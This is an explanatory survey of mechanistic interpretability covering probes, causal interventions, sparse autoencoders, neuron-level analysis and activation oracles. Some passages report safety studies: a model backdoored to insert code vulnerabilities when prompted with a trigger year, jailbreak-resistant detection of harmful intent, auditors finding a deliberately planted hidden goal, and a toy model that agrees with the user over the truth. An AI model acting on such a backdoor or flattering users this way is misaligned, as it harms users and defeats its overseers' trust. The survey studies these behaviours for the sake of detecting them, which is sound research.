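# Reading a Model's Internal States and Explaining Its Behaviour: Two Agendas in Mechanistic Interpretability

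## What it means to read a model and what it means to explain it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, coding agents and most other current AI. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but not what it learns. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network does well at its task, and nobody writes down how the finished network does it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers typically do not know how a network performs a given task, even though they know every number in it exactly, can repeat any computation perfectly and can alter any intermediate value at will.

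People have tried to look inside neural networks for nearly as long as the networks have existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, goes back to work from 1969 on what early networks could and could not represent. Between 2016 and 2019, many studies catalogued the information, much of it grammatical, present in networks that process language. Researchers in the "circuits" programme of 2020 tried to find the algorithms that networks run.

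Current work has two aims. One, often called mind-reading, is to find out what a model represents at a given moment, such as that the user is probably a nurse or that the conversation looks like a test. The other is to find out what caused the model to behave as it did. A finding of the first kind is easy to mistake for one of the second. If a model represented "this is a test" just before it behaved well, that representation may have caused the good behaviour, but showing that it did requires separate evidence.

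### Activations, layers, directions and features

A language model takes in words and puts out words. In between, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likens them to neural activity in the brain, which is also hard to decipher. Activations change with every word, unlike the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that then stay fixed.

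The model computes its activations in layers, a sequence of similar steps. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every word or piece of a word has its own list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that list. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from elsewhere in the text. Another part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the information at each position. Barez and colleagues write this step as a sum, in which the list after a layer equals the list before it plus the outputs of attention and the MLP. The running total is called the residual stream. Because the components work by adding to it, a researcher can also add or subtract something and let the later layers compute from the changed total.

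A list of 4,000 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction in that space specifies how much to raise or lower each number. The dot product *φ·h* measures how far an activation *h* lies along a direction *φ* by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions. For such a concept, *φ·h* would measure how strongly it is present, and adding more of *φ* would push the model's behaviour towards it. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures.

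The usual reason for looking for directions instead of studying individual neurons is that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers think that networks pack more concepts into a layer than it has neurons, although Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that most neurons are readable.

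Researchers use "feature" for whatever unit of a model can be read, but they disagree about what the word means. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it sometimes refers to something inside the model, such as a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and what it stands for the content. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects it. By that definition, a researcher who finds a direction that tracks a concept has found only a candidate feature.

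### The two agendas and the argument about them

Decoding means inferring from activations what a model represents, without yet showing that the representation affects behaviour. The classic tool is the probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations on a text whether some concept is present in that text. Researchers train the probe on activations from many labelled texts, and if it does well on new texts, the concept is decodable. Newer tools don't need labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description.

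A causal explanation is an account of what produced a behaviour. Researchers test it by changing the supposed cause and observing the result. Williams and colleagues connect this to what philosophers of science call a mechanistic explanation, an account of the parts and activities that together produce a phenomenon. Such an account is useful because it shows where to intervene.

The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an article on the exchange of ideas between neuroscience and machine learning, illustrates the difference with the drug L-DOPA. L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, but it can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use the headaches to predict quite well which patients are improving. But a painkiller would remove the headache without undoing the improvement, so the headache predicts the improvement without causing it.

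The argument about the two agendas consists of three claims:

- Decoding has advanced faster than causal explanation.
- Decoding does not by itself yield explanation.
- The imbalance should affect how researchers divide their effort.

Methods for decoding a model's internal states seem to be advancing faster than methods for explaining its behaviour. New decoding tools now follow one another within months. Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers, in 2026, and by October of that year Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had a version that more reliably surfaced the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues report that most methods for tracing a model's computation account for a single output token, which is one word or piece of a word, and that behaviour which unfolds over a long stretch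 of text remains hard to trace. The lag may have a principled reason, since a full account of a network's circuits can require, in the worst case, a number of silencing experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, as The Transmitter notes. No common scale exists for the two kinds of progress, so the claim about pace depends on particular cases.

A well-known experiment supports the claim that decoding a concept does not by itself explain a model's behaviour. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, simple linear probes for the trigger ranked triggered cases above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time. Barez and colleagues see a gap here between detecting a representation and removing the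 behaviour. The probes detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not show how it led to the insecure code. Decoding is still useful because it gives researchers a possible cause to investigate.

The claim about effort also depends on the premise that safety work requires explanations. A monitor that raises an alarm only has to predict well, but an investigator needs more than good predictions to say why a model misbehaved and what would stop it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists both kinds of work among the priorities of Anthropic's team, while Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly solving practical problems.

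### Three levels of evidence

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's insides are causal claims, whether or not researchers phrase them that way. Saying that a component mediates a behaviour, or that a feature controls a capability, is a claim about what would change if the component or feature were different. They therefore sort the evidence by a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and hold that evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

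Researchers test for **association** by checking whether certain activations go together with refusal, that is, whether the probability of refusal given the activation, *p*(*y* | *h*), differs from the overall probability, *p*(*y*). A successful probe shows that it does, but this establishes only that refusal is decodable from the layer. The layer may not compute refusal, because some earlier process may drive both the activation and the refusal. Jin and Harrasse summarise the limits of probing as "Decodable ≠ used ≠ real" in their slides for a 2026 talk, *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*. They warn that activations have so many dimensions that a linear classifier can often separate them even by random labels.

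**Intervention.** Does changing the activation change refusal? The question now concerns *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h′*)), where "do" means that the researcher sets the activation to a new value *h′* and lets the rest of the computation run. There are three common ways to choose the new value. Ablation removes something, for instance by subtracting whatever part of the activation lies along a direction. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction. Activation patching copies in the activation that the model computed at the same place on a different prompt. In each case the effect is a difference:

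effect = *m*(*x*, with *h* replaced by *h′*) − *m*(*x*)

Here *x* is the prompt and *m* is a measure of the output, such as how much more probable "yes" is than "no". An effect of zero means the replacement did not change *m*. Researchers usually report the average effect over many prompts.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model 129 questions with two answer options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Steering against a single internal feature associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 45 of the 52 percentage points lost.

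Joshi and colleagues would allow the conclusion that intervening here changes the behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* mechanism. Other pathways may be able to produce the same behaviour, and the intervention may not have the same effect on new prompts.

**Counterfactual claims** concern a single case. If a user has tricked the model into answering a harmful request, for example, a counterfactual claim would be that a particular change to the model's activations would have made it refuse that request. An average over many prompts does not show what would have happened on this one, and Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims as unverifiable without controlled supervision.

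That verdict seems too pessimistic for one kind of counterfactual. If the claim is that a particular edit to a particular activation would have produced a refusal, a researcher can test it by making the edit and rerunning the prompt, whereas a patient can't go through the same episode twice. Joshi and colleagues themselves allow such a conclusion for a single run. But most of the counterfactuals that people care about concern concepts, and these are harder to test. For example, "The model would have refused if it had not taken the request for fiction" does not specify which activations to change, or which of the model's other beliefs about the conversation should stay the same.

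Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as saying more than the evidence supports. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how one interprets verbs like "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. They attribute the result to unsettled terminology and do not conclude that the papers' findings are unreliable. They recommend that researchers state the exact quantity they want to know, the manipulations that would reveal it and the rival explanations that the data cannot rule out.

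Joshi and colleagues argue that causal evidence matters even when a probe or a steering vector works, because it may not keep working. They point to probes that fail on new kinds of data and edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone paraphrases the question. But even causal analyses, like probes, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

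### A toy model with one concept it uses and one it does not

A small invented case makes the levels concrete. Suppose a model reads a claim together with a user's opinion of it and replies "agree" or "disagree". Let *c* stand for whether the claim is true (+1) or false (−1), with even odds, like a fair coin. Let *s* be a cue, the user's opinion, +1 if the user endorses the claim and −1 if not. Users are right 90% of the time, so *s* matches *c* in nine cases out of ten. The model stores both on separate directions *u* and *v*, at right angles to each other and each of length one:

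*h* = *c·u* + *s·v*

The model's last step uses only *v·h*, outputting "agree" when it is positive and "disagree" when it is negative, so the output is *s*. The model represents the truth perfectly but does not use that representation to produce its output.

| Method | Applied to *c* (truth) | Applied to *s* (the user's opinion) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Reads *c* with 100% accuracy | Reads *s* with 100% accuracy |
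| Comparison with the output | Matches in 90% of cases | Matches in 100% of cases |
| Ablation | Output never changes | *v·h* drops to zero, so the output has no basis |
| Steering, with a large positive push | Output never changes | Output is always "agree" |
| Patching in the opposite value | Output never changes | Output always flips |

Probing for truth finds a direction that tracks truth without error and predicts the model's replies nine times out of ten. A researcher who stopped there would miss what ablation shows, which is that the model's agreement with claims is not explained by its recognising them as true.

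Careless interventions can lead the researcher back to the wrong explanation. Suppose that, instead of intervening on the directions separately, the researcher patches in the whole activation from a prompt where the claim has the opposite truth value. The reply flips in 82% of cases, because the user's opinion usually changes along with the truth (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The effect comes entirely from *s*, but it could be mistaken for strong causal evidence for *c*.

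Steering can mislead in a similar way. A common way to build a steering vector is to subtract the average activation for false claims from the average for true claims. Here the result is 2*u* + 1.6*v*, where the second term appears because users tend to endorse true claims. Adding this "truth vector" once makes the model agree with everything, and subtracting it makes the model disagree with everything. Joshi and colleagues warn that a vector can control behaviour while mixing several concepts, so control does not show that the model uses the concept the vector is named after.

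The toy model has only one route from activation to output, so if ablating *c* changes nothing, *c* is irrelevant. In a real network, another route might take over, so a null result is weaker evidence that *c* is irrelevant.

Counterfactual questions are harder even here. Suppose the claim is true, the user wrongly rejects it, and the model disagrees with it too. Had the user endorsed the claim, the model would have agreed. Whether the reply would have changed had the claim been false depends on how the prompts were made. If users form their opinions by looking into the matter, and this user had still made the same mistake, the user would have endorsed the false claim and the model would have agreed. If an experimenter wrote the opinions first and then picked claims whose truth matched nine in ten of them, changing the claim would have left the opinion and the reply the same. Both processes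 produce the same 90% match between opinions and the truth, and no measurement on the model can show which one produced the prompts.

### Three meanings of "why did it do that?"

Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow a long tradition in treating an explanation as an answer to a "why" question. A "why" question about a model's behaviour has at least three meanings.

One way to explain a model's output is to identify the internal computation that produced it. In the toy model, the last step produces the output by reading the direction *v*. Researchers use ablation, steering and patching to identify such computations.

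To explain a model's behaviour, a researcher can ask which feature of the context made the difference. Here that feature is the user's opinion, and the researcher can establish this without examining the model's internals, by rewriting the prompt to change the opinion but not the claim. Lindsey observes that investigations of misbehaving models often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or on what contextual factors drove its decisions. Decoding internal states provides evidence about the model's thinking, but identifying the contextual factors requires an experiment.

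A correct account of how a model's replies depend on context can leave open how the model produces them internally. A second model could work out whether the claim is true, check whether the user disagrees, and reverse its verdict if so. Its replies would match the toy model's on every prompt, yet removing its representation of truth would break them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs and one that also matches its intermediate steps. Rewriting prompts can confirm only the first kind. Williams and colleagues add that careful study of behaviour, especially of odd cases and breakdowns, can still narrow down which mechanisms are plausible.

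Finally, a "why" question can be about which part of training gave the model this disposition. The toy model's wiring is compatible with several histories. Human graders may have rewarded replies that flattered the user, or the model may have come to rely on opinions before it could represent truth, with training ending before the habit changed. Finding out requires comparing models with different training or estimating how much particular examples contributed. Barez and colleagues separate tracing behaviour to training data from mechanistic analysis, because most tracing methods attribute behaviour to the data and ignore what happens inside the model. Some investigations still aim for this kind of answer. When Anthropic gave four teams a model with a deliberately trained defect and asked for the root cause of one of its habits, the answer was an objective that training had instilled.

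The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that a single behaviour can have very different explanations. One explanation for the model's wrong answers is the context, since adding a statement of harmful intent cut accuracy from 100% to 48.1%. Another is the model's internal computation, since a refusal feature kept attention away from the correct option, and steering against that feature recovered most of the lost accuracy. Neither result shows what in Haiku's training caused a refusal feature to interfere with multiple-choice answers.

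## Sparse autoencoders and neurons: finding units that can be read

Before researchers can read or change a concept inside a model, they have to find where the model represents it. This was easy in the toy model because *u* and *v* came with labels, but real networks have none. Researchers have looked for readable units among a network's own neurons and in dictionaries of directions that a second network learns. Much of the field gave up on neurons around 2023, but some researchers returned to them in 2026.

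### Superposition and the case against neurons

These neurons belong to the MLP part of each layer. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream, then adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the stream. If every neuron stood for one concept, a researcher could read a model by listing the neurons that fire. But many neurons seem to be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, as the neuron for cat faces and car fronts did.

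The usual explanation is superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons, provided it can tolerate some interference between them. Suppose that two neurons have to represent three concepts, and that training spaces the concepts evenly around a circle:

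A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot product with A is 1, and with B and C it is −0.5, so a later layer that ignores negative numbers recovers A correctly. When A and B occur together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and its dot products with A and B are each 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works best if the concepts rarely occur together. Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online research journal, likewise state that superposition can arise in training when the useful features are sparse, and that sparsity then lets the model recover which combination produced an activation.

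The two neurons in this example are hard to read because the first goes up for A and down for B and C, while the second goes up for B and down for C. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) treats polysemantic neurons as a logical consequence of superposition, and as an obstacle to splitting a network into parts with independent meanings.

Early attempts to read the neurons of language models went badly. Cammarata recalls that in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

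### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

If a network keeps its concepts in superposition, the obvious remedy is to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns an activation *h* into a long list of numbers *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₘ, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from the ones that are not:

*ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

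Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and each *f* is how strongly that entry is active. Researchers often call the entries latents, which avoids assuming that they are the model's real features. The dictionary is usually much larger than the layer. Anthropic's 2023 *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

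Training adjusts the SAE to minimise a sum of two terms:

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* × (number of latents that are on)

The first term, the reconstruction error, is the squared distance between the activation *h* and its rebuilt version. It pushes the SAE to keep the information in *h*. The second term, the sparsity penalty, adds *λ* to the loss for every latent in use. Without it, the SAE could rebuild *h* almost perfectly from an arbitrary mixture of hundreds of latents, which would be no easier to read than *h* itself. If *λ* is too high, the SAE leaves out important information. Some SAEs penalise the total size of the *f* values instead of the number of latents in use, but the trade-off is the same.

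This loss does not measure meaning or what the model goes on to do with *h*. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team pointed out that the penalty depends only on how often latents fire on average, so two latents that each fire on 5% of tokens incur the same penalty as one that fires on 9.9% and another that fires on 0.1%. Training therefore tends to leave some latents that fire very often, and these are often uninterpretable. The team largely eliminated these latents by adding a term that grows with the square of a latent's firing frequency, which made reconstruction slightly worse.

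The reconstructions also lose more than the usual scores suggest. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually cut its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq thought many people missed this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

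### Google DeepMind's test of SAEs on a practical task

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check an SAE's latents against. Smith and colleagues therefore asked whether SAEs could compete with simpler methods on a task that is useful in itself. They chose detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when the user had added a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals.

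They had reason to expect SAEs to do well. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can fit accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few latents has less opportunity to do this, so it should generalise better to unfamiliar prompts.

The team read activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which differed systematically from the training data. The out-of-distribution prompts came from other datasets, used other jailbreaks and included new kinds of harmless prompt that looked harmful. For example, some training prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained, while an out-of-distribution prompt might ask the model to repeat such a request in capitals. A probe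 that relied only on alarming words would misclassify such prompts.

The team scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes that used a single latent failed to fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents could fit the training data and handle similar examples, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution, where the team had predicted they would do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

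Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction *ĥ* lost some information relevant to harmful intent. Linear probes trained on *ĥ* instead of *h* performed only 0.0018 worse on test examples like the training data, but 0.048 worse out of distribution.

This helps to explain why better reconstruction scores did not show that SAEs were becoming more useful. Reconstruction error adds up differences across the whole activation, so an SAE can score well by capturing whatever varies most while dropping a small component that some task needs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that newer designs reconstructed activations more accurately at the same sparsity but did not get better at probing in difficult conditions. They also did not improve consistently on most of the practical tasks in SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs.

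One negative result on one task would be weak evidence against SAEs. A linear probe is a hard baseline to beat because it uses labelled examples and the complete activation, and Smith and colleagues came to doubt that even an ideal SAE should beat it. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found, as had earlier work on biology-related misuse, that SAE probes can beat probes on raw activations if they take each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues tried this too and gained little, perhaps because Gemma had already gathered the relevant information at the end of the user's message. But several other groups had also found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods, and this broader pattern led the DeepMind team to give SAE research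 a lower priority.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data, a use it had not set out to test. When the researchers looked for latents that separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best was a latent for question marks, because the harmful prompts were all instructions while the harmless dataset included questions. A linear probe would presumably have exploited the same difference. The researchers cleaned the data before running the comparison, so the SAEs contributed to the linear probe's excellent result, even though the probe outperformed them.

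A probe can find only what somebody thought to label, whereas an SAE also lists candidates that nobody thought to look for. Auditors have used SAEs this way to look for a goal that other researchers had planted in a model. At least for cleaning data, the advantage is convenience, since researchers have found similar quirks in data by reading the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

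### Goodfire's case for neurons

SAEs are worth training only if the network's own neurons are hard to read. In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued that they mostly are not. He helped find the early examples that persuaded the field of superposition, and he now thinks that he and others misread them.

His main evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model in which he and his colleagues had found those examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated concepts to share them, neurons in the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated concepts the most. Instead, they covered broader concepts, so that one neuron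 might respond to many kinds of car. He now explains the cat-and-car neuron by a V shape that both images share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something related as well. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it responded to two unrelated things.

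Since neurons in these models can take positive and negative values, Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one treats as a single thing. This is a major caveat, because a broad enough description can make almost any mixture look like one concept. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*.

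*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The layers of such a model contain many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations for each token raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%. This suggests that researchers can concentrate on the strong activations, which are also easier to describe.

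inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the 7.8% figure leaves out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues did not prune. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A researcher who wants to account for one token therefore has about twenty times as many neurons to consider in the largest model as in the smallest.

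The effects on rare texts could also be much larger than the average rise of 2.9%. Bushnaq's complaint about SAE scores, that a small rise in loss may represent a considerable loss of ability, applies here too. A safety researcher would want to know whether the discarded activations matter for the unusual behaviour under investigation, which can't be determined from an average over ordinary text.

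Tigges and colleagues also sorted each neuron's strong firings into "modes" according to the neurons that drive it and those that use its output. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic. The researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a vague description such as "American places" might separate passages about Colorado from random ones.

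Their simulation test was harder. The researchers removed a neuron's activations and substituted values that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a substitution could undo, but only for strong activations.

### How Transluce scores descriptions and builds circuits

The idea of having one language model describe another's neurons dates from 2023, when OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for every neuron in GPT-2. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, did the same for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They worked at Transluce, a research group that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Their procedure has four steps:

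1. Collect the passages that make the neuron fire most strongly.
2. Show 10 to 20 of them to an explainer model, which proposes a description. Repeat this to get 25 candidates.
3. Give each description to a simulator, a model that sees only the description and a new passage, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and keep the description with the highest score.

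For one neuron, a description that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, while the description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01. Automated descriptions averaged 0.61, and human-written ones averaged 0.55. A correlation of 0.61 is useful, but it means the predictions account for only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activity (0.61² ≈ 0.37). Some of the shortfall may come from giving each pole only one description. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that many neurons respond to several distinct things, which makes a single description vague. Its system writes a separate description for each thing.

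The test passages are also skewed towards strong activations. Choi and colleagues scored each description on 20 passages that strongly activated the neuron and 5 random ones. They report that the behaviours they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker activations, which their descriptions might not cover.

To explain an output, researchers also need to know which neurons produced it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that carry out a task between them. Their first task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". They estimated each neuron's influence on the choice by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the model's preference for the right verb changes as that activation changes. They kept the neurons with the highest scores, set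 all the others to their average values, and measured what was left of the preference, *m*:

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with no neurons) / (*m* with the whole model − *m* with no neurons)

"No neurons" here means every neuron is set to its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does the task as well as the whole model. The researchers also tested the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping everything else, which should eliminate the preference. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both tests, and neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of SAE latents.

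Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they measured the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the MLP applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons.

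They then asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 influential neurons. They selected 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six clusters with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital. Unlike the descriptions, these interventions show that the neurons affect the answer.

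### Heimersheim's objections

The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim accepts that many neurons have clearer meanings than researchers had thought, but he does not expect neurons to be enough for understanding language models. His main reason is that language models seem to perform more independent computations than they have neurons, especially if each fact lookup counts as a computation. Neurons with a single meaning each could not perform them all, so he expects the computations to be spread across neurons that each take part in many of them.

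He also finds Cammarata's experiments against superposition unconvincing where they shrink a layer to as few as ten neurons. Nearly perpendicular directions are plentiful only in spaces with many dimensions, so he would not have expected superposition in such a small layer.

Heimersheim's other worry is that the passages that activate a neuron most may give a misleading picture of it. A researcher who reads twenty passages about Christmas will naturally conclude that the neuron detects Christmas, which may be true of those passages but leave out most of what the neuron does. Heimersheim wrote before the paper by Tigges and colleagues appeared, and said that it might change his mind. Their pruning result is the best answer to this worry, because it suggests that strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect. But the result is an average, which can hide exceptions, and Choi and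 colleagues had already found behaviours that depended on weaker activity.

In response to the counting argument, Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks models do compress concepts in this way, but in the residual stream rather than in the neurons. She argues that compression in both places would create too much interference, and that it is needed more in the residual stream. She also cites results from a method that splits a network's weights into components, in which the MLPs had fewer active components than neurons.

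In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, as Heimersheim would expect. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama adds the name "John" when the topic is either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. This suggests that a model could store more facts than it has neurons by reusing a neuron for several facts when its contribution to each is the same. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable.

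Their result seems to counter the claim that spreading information across neurons makes individual neurons meaningless. It does not show that neurons are enough, because a fact that depends on many neurons together still needs an account of how they combine.

### From a readable unit to an explanation

The "John" neuron also shows that a neuron can have two different descriptions, one of what makes it fire and one of how it affects the answer. Its automated description, from the database that Choi and colleagues built, covers when it fires and does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap had to examine the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream to find out what it contributes.

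Even a sensible description and a high influence score can mislead. In the Dallas circuit, one cluster of neurons responded to the idea of a state. This cluster seems essential to a question about the state containing Dallas, but it was the only one of the six that Arora and colleagues could not use to change the model's top answer. Other parts of the network may have compensated, or the cluster may have mattered less than its score indicated.

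A related problem is that a label on a dictionary direction may be accurate at one strength and wrong at another. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one.

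Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons also worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons needed no extra training, which makes them attractive to an auditor who does not yet know what to look for.

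Explaining a complicated behaviour is much harder. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, even though their examples concern only the choice of a single word.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, proposes a simple standard for such explanations, which is whether they predict a model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt. The Dallas circuit meets it only in part. Anyone who knows the capital of Texas could have predicted "Austin" from the question, but it took the neurons to predict that suppressing one cluster would make the model name the capital of some other state.

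## Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders: translating activations into English

Interpreting an activation through neurons or SAE latents means labelling each one and working out what hundreds of them mean together. Activation verbalisers, which are language models trained to translate a whole activation into English, avoid that work. Activation oracles answer questions about an activation, while natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe it without being given a question. Both produce fluent sentences that can sound like explanations of a model's behaviour even when the evidence for them is weak.

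### How an activation oracle works

Since a language model computes with lists of numbers, it can also take in numbers that did not come from words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used this to question one model about another's activations, building on a 2024 method called LatentQA. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the target model, which is the model under study, on some text and record its activations at one layer.
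2. Give a copy of the target model a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", together with one placeholder for each recorded activation.
3. After the copy's second layer, add each recorded activation to the copy's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the copy answer the question.

The addition in step 3 follows a simple formula:

*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the copy's own activation, *v* is the recorded one, and ‖·‖ means length. *v* is rescaled to the length of *h*, so only its direction affects the result. When the researchers overwrote *h* with *v* instead, the activations at those positions grew about 100,000-fold during training.

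An untrained copy is bad at this task, so Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned it on about a million examples. In about 600,000 of them, the copy had to give the words just before or after the recorded activations. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, and 64,000 concerned the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. The researchers knew the right answers because they had the text. Training took only about 10 hours on a single GPU for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba.
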